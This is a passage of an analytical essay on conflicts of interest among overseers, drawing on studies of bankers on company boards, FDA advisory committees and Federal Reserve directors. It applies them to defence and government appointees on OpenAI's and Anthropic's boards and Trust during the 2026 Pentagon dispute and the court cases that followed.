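A banker on the board of an ordinary company has two loyalties that can conflict. A good director wants the company to borrow only what it can use well, but a bank wants to lend to anyone who will reliably repay. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) used this conflict to test whom bankers favour in *Financial expertise of directors*, which followed 282 large American companies from 1988 to 2001. In an average year, about 27 per cent had a commercial banker on the board and 16 per cent had an investment banker.

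In the 2007 draft of the study, Güner and colleagues estimated that companies with a commercial banker on the board took loans about $347 million larger than those of similar companies without one. The extra credit went mostly to the companies that needed it least, those with easy access to finance. For them, having a director whose bank took part in the loan was associated with about $911 million of additional borrowing, compared with $213 million for companies that found it harder to raise money. These estimates are rough because only 89 of the 1,288 loans involved a director's bank.

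The borrowers with easy access to finance don't seem to have had good uses for the money. Those that borrowed from a director's bank had poorer investment prospects than others in their industry, and their return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the industry between the year before the loan and the year after. They were no more likely to default, so the banks were making safe loans. Loans from directors' banks also cost more than loans to companies with no banker on the board, in a simple comparison that doesn't adjust for differences between the borrowers.

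Investment bankers earn fees when companies sell bonds or buy other companies. Companies with an investment banker on the board paid underwriting fees about 11 per cent below the average when they sold bonds, but only if a different bank from the director's handled the sale. When these companies bid for others, their shares lost 1.33 per cent relative to the market in the five days around the announcement, compared with 0.32 per cent for other bidders. That gap is statistically weak overall, but it was about twice as large, and more reliable, when the target was a private company, whose value is harder for outsiders to judge.

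A later study of nearly 2,500 acquisitions between 1999 and 2008 found the opposite. Companies with investment bankers on their boards had announcement returns 0.8 per cent higher, worth about $36 million to shareholders (Carrier Management, 2014). Jiang, one of the researchers, said they had looked only at bankers without a conflict of interest. If that explains why the results differ, a banker's knowledge helps the company when the banker's employer has nothing to gain from the deal. But the two studies also covered different companies and mostly different years.

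Companies that already plan to borrow may appoint bankers for that reason. To check for this, Güner and colleagues used a banking crisis in the late 1970s and early 1980s that made bankers less attractive as directors. Companies that happened to fill many seats between 1976 and 1985 ended up with fewer bankers, for reasons unrelated to their later plans. When the researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of bankers on investment, they still found one, though the estimate was less precise. They had no similar test for investment bankers.

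The directors' motives are less clear. Geoffrey Tate, one of the three researchers, asked in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton whether the bankers were exploiting their position or "simply doing a bad job in their advisory role". The result on underwriting fees is evidence against incompetence, because investment bankers could apparently get a company better terms when their own bank's income was not at risk.

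The study can't settle whether bankers still favour their bank after they retire, which is the question that matters most for AI companies. It classified retired bankers as ordinary business executives unless they had kept a seat on their bank's board, on the assumption that they no longer had a reason to favour the bank. Two findings indirectly give this assumption some support. Financial experts with no tie to a financial institution had little measurable effect on the companies' policies, and bankers had hardly any effect on chief executives' pay, where their banks had nothing to gain. But bankers may not have a distinctive view of executive pay, so the second finding is only weak evidence against the idea that a shared outlook shapes how they act on boards.

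### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs but makes the final decision itself. Committee members disclose their financial ties and vote in public, so these committees are among the best places to look for bias in an oversight body.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant had a financial tie to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review), to a competitor or to another affected company. Committee members recused themselves (stayed out of the meeting) in only 1 per cent of attendances.

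The researchers then recalculated the results of 76 meetings at which committees had voted on a particular drug, leaving out the members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4. These counts can exaggerate the bias, because many committees had voted unanimously for the drug, and removing anyone from a unanimous vote makes the margin smaller. The recalculation did not change any committee's recommendation. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the agency's supporters took this as proof that its rules were working.

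Votes by members with conflicts of interest seem to change few results, but they can matter in close and important cases. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent among members without such ties. Lurie and colleagues note that without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market, though their own analysis did not include this meeting. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a later review of three cancer drugs in which one of six recommendations would have been different without the members who had ties.

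A biased vote may matter more on the small bodies that oversee AI companies. A typical FDA meeting in Lurie's sample had about 13 voters. One member's vote would decide the result about 23 per cent of the time if each of the others were equally likely to vote either way. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members after Lawrence Summers left the board. If stopping a release takes three votes, one member's vote would decide the result about 38 per cent of the time on the same assumption. Real members influence each other, so these figures only illustrate the effect of size.

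A member with a tie could also sway colleagues during the discussion, and removing that member's vote afterwards would not undo this. Lurie and colleagues looked for this effect and found no relationship between the proportion of members with ties and the committee's overall vote, but their sample was small enough that they could have missed a modest effect.

The most surprising result was that members with ties to a competitor were 20 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than members of the same committee without such ties. If they were protecting their investments, they should usually have voted against it. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any tie to the industry may be a sign of a favourable attitude to it, which would be a shared outlook rather than a financial interest. Another possibility is that approval of one company's drug makes it easier for a competitor to get a similar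 drug approved. Members with ties to the sponsor itself were slightly less likely to vote for the drug, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and could easily be due to chance.

The FDA then hired a contractor, ERG, which obtained Lurie's data and extended the analysis to 2008. ERG also found no statistically significant link between members' financial ties and their votes.

### One sponsor or many

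A much larger study, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), later found a bias that the earlier ones had missed. She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 people between 1997 and 2011, and separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

Her results are odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of voting yes divided by the chance of voting no, and an odds ratio of 2 means these odds are twice those of a member with no ties. The table converts the ratios into percentages for a hypothetical question on which 60 per cent of members without ties vote for the sponsor.

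| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The figure for members with ties to both sides could easily be due to chance. A scientist paid by five drug companies loses little by offending one, whereas a scientist who advises only one may have no other company to turn to. This fits Emerson's account of power, in which dependence falls as alternatives increase. Ties to competitors may also cancel out, because a new drug can take sales from another company that pays the same scientist.

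The scientists on a company's advisory board may also have favoured its research from the start, since a company is likely to invite people who already think well of its work. They may become more committed as they help with it, and might then vote for the drug even if nobody paid them. The study can't rule this out because scientists' ties to companies are not random.

The advisory-board result also rests on fewer people than the others. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) lists the six most common kinds of tie, and advisory boards are not among them. Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone also tended to vote more favourably. But members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

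Whether members appear to favour industry depends on how a tie is defined. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* finds a weak tendency for members with conflicts to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but under a broader definition they were significantly less likely to do so. Expertise and other personal characteristics explained votes better than money did. Counting the overseers with "links to industry" is therefore a poor way to predict how they will vote.

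These studies also observe only the members whom the FDA allowed to take part. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 15 recusals at 17 recent meetings of the committees that review opioids. If the FDA removes the people with the largest conflicts, studies of the remaining votes will understate the bias those people would have shown.

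Some ties involve no personal payment. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) found that at 38 per cent of committee meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one such representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11 per cent of meetings, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently. The finding is still relevant to AI companies, because an overseer who owns no shares may run a think tank or charity that relies on donations from a defence contractor or a bank.

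### Bankers on the boards of the Federal Reserve Banks

The drug committees try to limit conflicts of interest, whereas US law builds one into the Federal Reserve System. Twelve regional Reserve Banks carry out much of the central bank's work, including supervising many commercial banks. Each has nine directors, and the banks in its region elect six of them.

| Class | Seats | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | Ties to banks |
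|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Member banks | Member banks | May work for a bank |
| B | 3 | Member banks | The public | May not work for a bank or sit on its board |
| C | 3 | The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors | The public | May not work for a bank, sit on its board or own its shares |

The directors approve budgets, advise on the economy and help set one of the central bank's interest rates, but they do not supervise individual banks. The Class B and C directors also choose the Reserve Bank's president.

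During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Reserve Banks lent more than a trillion dollars to the financial sector. GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), a review ordered by Congress, identified at least 18 current or former directors, from nine of the twelve Reserve Banks, with ties to institutions that used the emergency programmes. But it found no evidence that directors had helped decide who could borrow or on what terms, and no sign of systematic favouritism. Borrowers connected to a director got the same terms as everyone else.

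The auditors read board minutes and interviewed directors at all twelve Reserve Banks, which is good evidence about formal decisions, but minutes are less likely to record telephone calls. Staff at the New York Reserve Bank consulted some directors' companies while designing the programmes. They consulted General Electric, whose chief executive was a Class B director, when planning support for a kind of short-term corporate borrowing that the company used heavily. Officials said they would have consulted such companies anyway, which is plausible.

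The best-known dispute involved Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs who still sat on its board and owned its shares when he became a Class C director and chairman of the New York Reserve Bank in January 2008. The rules allowed this because Goldman was an investment bank that the Federal Reserve did not supervise. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, Goldman became a bank holding company, which made Friedman ineligible for his seat.

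The New York Reserve Bank asked for a waiver in October 2008 without consulting its full board. The board already had one empty seat, and officials thought it would be hard to find a new chairman during the crisis. They also came to expect the bank's president to leave for the Treasury, and Friedman would lead the search for a successor. The Board of Governors, which Ben Bernanke then chaired, granted the waiver in January 2009. It did not know that Friedman had since acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan. He resigned in May.

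*Good News for Some Banks* (Adams, 2021) recounts two journalists' suggestion that Friedman had a reason to influence Goldman's rescue. That does not show he did so, and GAO found that directors were generally not involved in the emergency programmes. The case better supports the lesson that an overseer can acquire a conflict of interest without changing jobs. If an AI company's overseer had owned shares in another firm for years, that acceptable investment would become a conflict as soon as the company signed a large contract with the firm.

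### What the directors' banks gained

Adams examined whether directors' banks benefited, looking at their share prices and at how the Federal Reserve treated them. When a banker won a seat on a Reserve Bank board, the bank's shares rose by about 1 per cent more than the market. When the new director came from another kind of company, its shares fell by 0.57 per cent relative to the market. The gains were larger for seats at the New York Reserve Bank and during the financial crisis.

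Better information may explain some of this. Adams studied records of 263 meetings in New York and found that Class A directors were more likely to attend when staff were due to report on the financial sector or the economy. Investors also reacted more strongly to these directors buying shares in their own banks if they were serving on a Reserve Bank board at the time. Investors may have thought the directors knew more while serving, but their reaction does not show that anyone traded on confidential information.

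The evidence of lenient supervision is weaker. Banks were less likely to receive a severe penalty from the Federal Reserve while they held a seat. When Adams tried to correct for the fact that banks do not get seats at random, she found that banks with a seat received more penalties overall, but mainly mild ones. She suggests they may have taken more risks because they expected gentle treatment. However, a bank that broke many minor rules and no major ones would produce the same pattern.

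The GAO and Adams findings may be compatible. GAO asked whether directors took part in lending decisions, but a bank can benefit from a seat even if its representative never influences a vote. Similarly, a retired general on an AI company's board could tell former colleagues at the defence ministry what the company is planning. The ministry would gain information while the company's safety standards stayed the same. Showing that a constituency benefits from a seat therefore does not establish reorientation.

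Limits on employment and shareholding do not guarantee a varied board either. Of the 91 Reserve Bank directors who answered GAO's survey, 56 had experience in financial markets, although only a third of the seats represent banks. Elul found in *A Seat at the Table* that directors since 1975 have been more conservative than the average American campaign donor. This suggests that directors share an outlook even though they are chosen in three different ways, but their political opinions are only indirect evidence of how they make decisions about a particular bank.

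### A general or central banker with no stake

The three explanations lead to different expectations about someone who has left the armed forces or a central bank and owns nothing the overseers' decisions could affect.

| Explanation | Expected bias | When it should be strongest | Evidence from other boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current financial interest | None | While the person has a stake | Good, especially for ties to a single company |
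| Hope of a future job | Towards possible employers | When the person wants more work and a term is ending | Thin |
| Shared outlook | Towards the views of former colleagues | On subjects where those colleagues mostly agree | Suggestive |

If money is the main cause of bias, a general who has sold every defence share should be as impartial as anyone else. A military pension doesn't depend on whether the Pentagon buys an AI system, so it would not change this, but consulting work, paid speeches or donations to an organisation the general runs might. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that one important client is more worrying than several small ones.

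The hope of a future job is harder to detect because there may be nothing to disclose at the time of the vote. Science (2018) investigated drug companies' payments to FDA committee members after they had voted, which it called "pay-later" conflicts. These payments could be rewards for their votes, but companies also want to hire leading experts, and a member paid in 2015 may not have expected it in 2010. A convincing study would compare members who wanted industry work with equally expert members who did not.

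A retired general could go on to work for a defence contractor, an investment firm or, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move at Anthropic showed, the AI company itself. A general who hoped for a job with the company would have reason to favour its executives, whatever the Pentagon wanted. A former central banker near the end of a career, with a secure reputation and no wish for another post, has much less reason to please anyone.

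A shared outlook would remain even if a member sold every share and promised never to take another job. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a report chapter on the FDA's committees, treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflict. A shared outlook can also make an overseer stricter. A general may be strict about espionage but lenient about military uses, or may worry more about falling behind a rival country than about releasing a model too early. A former central banker may be alert to a model that could disrupt payments or cause a bank run, but slower to take seriously a danger with no precedent in economic history.

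For members with no financial stake, a shared outlook is the most likely source of bias, though the direct evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about money. Many of their votes would not help to identify this bias. A general who supports a sale to the armed forces may be hoping for a job with a contractor, may sympathise with former colleagues or may have soundly judged that the sale is safe. A decision on whether to publish research that a foreign military could use would be more informative, because nobody stands to earn much from the decision and a general's former colleagues would probably want the research kept secret.

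## Defence and government figures on the boards

OpenAI and Anthropic were both already working with the US military when Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board and Richard Fontaine joined Anthropic's Trust, so neither man started that work. They may still have affected how far it went.

### OpenAI's military work

Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman, left OpenAI's board in 2023 after two years, while the company's usage policy still banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI deleted those words but continued to forbid using its models to develop weapons or hurt anyone. A week later, Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said many people had thought the old wording ruled out work the company approved of, such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon.

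Nakasone was then still head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, and of the military's Cyber Command. He retired in February. OpenAI appointed him on 13 June and gave him a seat on its Safety and Security Committee, created about two weeks earlier. The company said he would help it protect its systems and understand how AI could detect cyberattacks. That was a good reason to choose him, because OpenAI can't enforce its usage rules on a model that a foreign intelligence service has stolen, and few people know more than Nakasone about how such services work.

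Critics were more worried about the NSA's record on surveillance. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights and told people never to trust OpenAI. A narrower objection is that people tell ChatGPT a lot about themselves, and the NSA under Nakasone bought records of Americans' internet use from commercial data brokers, as he confirmed in a letter to a senator in December 2023. He might regard as normal some surveillance that other overseers would question, though the purchases don't suggest that he would hand over anyone's conversations.

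| Date | Appointment | OpenAI's military policy and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | | Joins a Pentagon research agency's cybersecurity competition |
| January 2024 | | Deletes its ban on military and warfare uses |
| June 2024 | Nakasone joins the board and the safety committee | |
| December 2024 | | Agrees to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defence against drones |
| June 2025 | | Wins a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million |
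| February 2026 | | Agrees to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network |
| November 2026 | Dan Driscoll becomes an adviser | |

OpenAI's military work grew a lot after Nakasone arrived. It had begun with defending computer networks, and the 2025 contract covered prototypes for "warfighting" as well as office work. But other developers also expanded their military work or made room for it at about the same time. Meta opened its models to US defence agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Neither company had a retired general overseeing model safety. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's. The Pentagon's growing AI budget, or a shared fear of falling behind China, explains this pattern better than one director's appointment does.

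Dan Driscoll, OpenAI's latest recruit from defence, does not have a board seat. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*, reported that Driscoll would advise on how AI can strengthen national security, mainly by helping US allies use it responsibly. He had left the Pentagon in September after months of tension with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have hired him mainly to win Hegseth's goodwill, although he went to law school with the vice president, JD Vance.

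Driscoll's position as an adviser shows that a company can hire defence expertise without changing who oversees its safety. If OpenAI had only wanted someone with ties to the Pentagon in 2024, it could have made Nakasone an adviser too. It may have given him a seat overseeing safety because it wanted his judgement on security, or because someone of his standing would not have accepted a lesser role.

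### Anthropic's defence work and its trustees

Anthropic had a trustee from national security before Fontaine. Jason Matheny, one of the original five trustees, had run the US intelligence agencies' research programme and worked in the Biden White House. He left the Trust in December 2023, before most of Anthropic's defence work began.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. It also cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. The clearance came before the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by August 2024, before Fontaine became a trustee in June 2025.

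When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment to the Trust, Dario Amodei said he had "long believed" that democracies needed to stay ahead in responsible AI development. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose experts mostly share that view. If he influenced the Trust, he was probably reinforcing a belief Amodei already held.

| Date | Appointment | Anthropic's military policy and contracts |
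|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | Intelligence and defence agencies start using Claude |
| March 2025 | | The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins the Trust | |
| July 2025 | | Signs a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | | The Pentagon asks it to remove all limits on use |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins the Trust | |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board | Refuses to remove its last two limits, and loses its government work |
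| June 2026 | | Withdraws two models after a Commerce Department order |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves the Trust for an executive post | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins the Trust | Asks an appeals court to rehear its case against the Pentagon |

Cuéllar had served in three presidential administrations and helped to lead California's working group on advanced AI. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment on 21 January and said that two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, were leaving. Bahl ran an anti-poverty charity, and Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. This left Neil Buddy Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar as the three trustees. Fontaine and Cuéllar had spent much of their careers in or close to government.

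Robinson had been a trustee since 2023, and Anthropic said that his term had ended, which is an ordinary reason to leave. A sceptic might still see his departure as a sign of cooptation, because one sign of it at the Tennessee Valley Authority was that the agency shut out its allies' rivals. Trump administration officials dislike effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and includes many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In February Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the movement's rhetoric.

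Liddell's appointment in mid-February looks more like an attempt to avert a threat. He had been a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House. If the trustees hoped he would calm the current one, they were soon disappointed, because the administration cut Anthropic off about two weeks after he joined the board. But Anthropic had another good reason to want him, since it was preparing to go public and he had been finance chief of General Motors when that company did so in 2010. Companies usually spend months recruiting a director, so the search probably began before anyone expected an ultimatum, though perhaps not before the Pentagon had made its demand.

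### The two limits

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. Pentagon officials told Anthropic that it would have to drop its limits and let the military and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract.

Anthropic had already done much to accommodate the military. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In the negotiations it gave up most of its remaining limits, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision, and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had been in its Pentagon terms from the beginning, so they predated Fontaine's appointment.

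Amodei argued the case in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, between December and March. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people from them.

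The Pentagon had a serious argument too. Elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights, within the laws Congress passes, and Anthropic was not elected. Hegseth said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Michael complained that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon phoned to ask permission, which would work badly during a battle. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the government and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

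The limits were also weaker than either side made them sound. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or change or switch off a model once the military had it. No trustee or director could therefore have used the company's own systems to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms. An overseer with a security clearance and good contacts might have had a better chance of finding out.

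On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a legal category meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

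Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Michael kept negotiating, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

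### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI appeared to have obtained terms the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic.

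The companies differed on who would set the limits. OpenAI said its agreement allowed all lawful purposes and tied its restrictions largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even where the law permitted the use. The difference will seem to have little practical effect to someone who thinks surveillance law is adequate, but Amodei considers that law out of date, and anyone who agrees with him will think OpenAI gave up the limits that mattered. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". After wider criticism, Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company added more explicit wording against the surveillance of Americans.

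OpenAI's signature also weakened Anthropic's position. By Emerson's reasoning, the labs would have been stronger if they had all insisted on the same conditions. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but their employers did not hold out with Anthropic, so the Pentagon could replace it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September.

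Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for cyber defence. The NSA and NASA reportedly began using it, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. Anthropic's technology evidently gave it more bargaining power with these agencies than its overseers' contacts had given it with Hegseth.

### Two courts, two answers

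Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than comparable AI models. Lin cancelled one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also said the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. The government's earlier appeal in the case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

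An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

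Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon purchases that the surviving designation covers, but it can work for other agencies and for contractors' civilian businesses.

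Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude on the company's terms. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June also barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on unless the government approves. An AI company that wants military work now has less room to set limits than Anthropic had in 2025, regardless of who sits on its board.

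### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's other clash with the government that year was over a nearly opposite complaint. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had applied export controls to AI models and access to them. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

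Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says the company did this to make sure it complied.

The Commerce Department did not publish its order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. The Pentagon, by contrast, had earlier complained that Anthropic restricted its models too much. The Commerce Department allowed some trusted partners access and ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

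If the government was right about the controls, the order raises the question of why Anthropic's overseers, whose job is partly to stop the company releasing a model before it is safe, did not do so. The order is a poor test of whether they favoured the government, because the company had little choice but to comply. Former officials could have helped to end the order within 18 days by explaining the company's safeguards to people they knew. But Anthropic's engineers and lawyers could also have explained them, and there is no public evidence that the trustees or Liddell were involved.

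### What the members did

Lin's account of the negotiations with the Pentagon names two people on Anthropic's side, Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck. It doesn't mention the trustees or the outside directors. The statements Anthropic filed with its first motion in March came from five executives and a lawyer.

This is weak evidence that Fontaine, Cuéllar and Liddell stayed out of the dispute. Lawyers call witnesses who can prove a legal point, and a trustee's private advice to Amodei would not show whether the government had broken the law. The three men may have talked to the Pentagon throughout February, or they may have learned of Amodei's decision from the news.

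Under the rules, the trustees could not order Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms, but they could have used their new power over most of the board's seats to press for a settlement. Anthropic did not settle, then or in the months of litigation that followed, so Fontaine and Cuéllar, two of the three trustees, probably at least tolerated the refusal.

A trustee who shared his former colleagues' opinions might well have supported Amodei. Former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers filed a brief for Anthropic, as did former national security officials and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. "The military" is too broad a constituency for judging such appointments, because the officials who control contracts today may disagree with the generals and diplomats who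 served before them. Liddell's position in February would be the most interesting to know, because he had worked for Trump.

Nakasone's part in OpenAI's agreement is equally unclear. The safety committee rules on new models, so a contract to run existing ones on a classified network may never have come before it. If it did, Nakasone would have been the member best able to judge whether the Pentagon's promises about surveillance meant much, but he would also have had the closest ties to the people making them.

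### Cuéllar's move from trustee to executive

Cuéllar had been a trustee for about seven months when the company he was supposed to check hired him as its chief global affairs officer.

He probably did not join the Trust with the job in mind, because when he was appointed in January he planned to return to Stanford University that summer to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. He changed his mind between January and August, and for part of that time he may have been both an overseer and a candidate for a job. The danger resembles the "pay-later" conflicts that *Science* described on drug committees.

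The Trust elected Liddell in February and Vas Narasimhan in April, so Cuéllar now works for a company with two directors he probably helped choose. He was also a trustee during the Pentagon dispute and the June order, and the company's relations with governments are presumably now a large part of his job.

How worrying this is depends on when he and the company first discussed the post and when he stopped taking part in the Trust's decisions. If both happened in late July, the prospect of a job had little time to affect him. If the talks began in the spring and he kept voting, his part in the Trust's decisions from then on would deserve less confidence.

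His departure also left the trustees with less expertise of their own. Shah had said in January that they needed people who understood competition between states, and had called Cuéllar's background invaluable. They now have to ask one of Amodei's employees for that knowledge. The Trust has since added Stubbs, who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence. He can replace some of the technical knowledge but not Cuéllar's experience in law and diplomacy.

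Cuéllar may now have more influence over how Anthropic behaves than he did as a trustee, because he can take part in decisions before they are made. The public might benefit if he brings the Trust's concerns into management. But he can no longer vote to remove a director, and Amodei can dismiss him.

### Did the seats follow the strategy or change it?

The timelines support the view that both companies chose to work with the military first and then influenced their oversight by selecting overseers who were comfortable with that choice. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use five months before it appointed Nakasone, and Anthropic's models were in government use before Fontaine arrived. The companies may have discussed these seats privately long before announcing them, but Nakasone was still running the NSA when OpenAI changed its policy.

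The members may later have made their colleagues more willing to accept military work, and this is harder to rule out. OpenAI's drone project and the classified network both came after Nakasone joined the board. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits while Fontaine was a trustee. Since Meta and Google made similar changes, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have gone in this direction anyway, but they might have gone more slowly or asked for more in return. For example, a director who opposed the drone project would have had a harder time if a retired general was there to call it defensive.

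At best, the appointments helped Anthropic keep its last two limits. Amodei could have refused more confidently if Fontaine had told him that many senior officers agreed with him about autonomous weapons. Fontaine and Cuéllar could also have warned him what the administration might do, so that he could prepare. Nobody has produced evidence that either happened. Amodei would probably have refused without the Trust's help, because the limits predated both appointments, he had defended them in public, and his employees and many of his customers would have noticed if he had abandoned them.

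Both companies had national security figures among their overseers in February 2026, yet one signed with the Pentagon and the other, Anthropic, refused. Appointing a retired general or a former official does not guarantee that a company will give the Pentagon what it wants. Anthropic also lost its military work, even though a former member of the Defense Policy Board sat on its Trust and a former Trump aide sat on its board. If the appointments were meant to prevent this, they failed. The Pentagon got most of what it wanted by changing suppliers.

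## Bankers and economists on the boards

Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon's business, but neither it nor OpenAI could grow without investors and computing power. A banker on either company's board therefore comes from a field that the company needs more than it needs the military.

### The bill for computing power

Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of about $93.5 billion from its November share sale, plus $26 billion from a private sale to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reported that the price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

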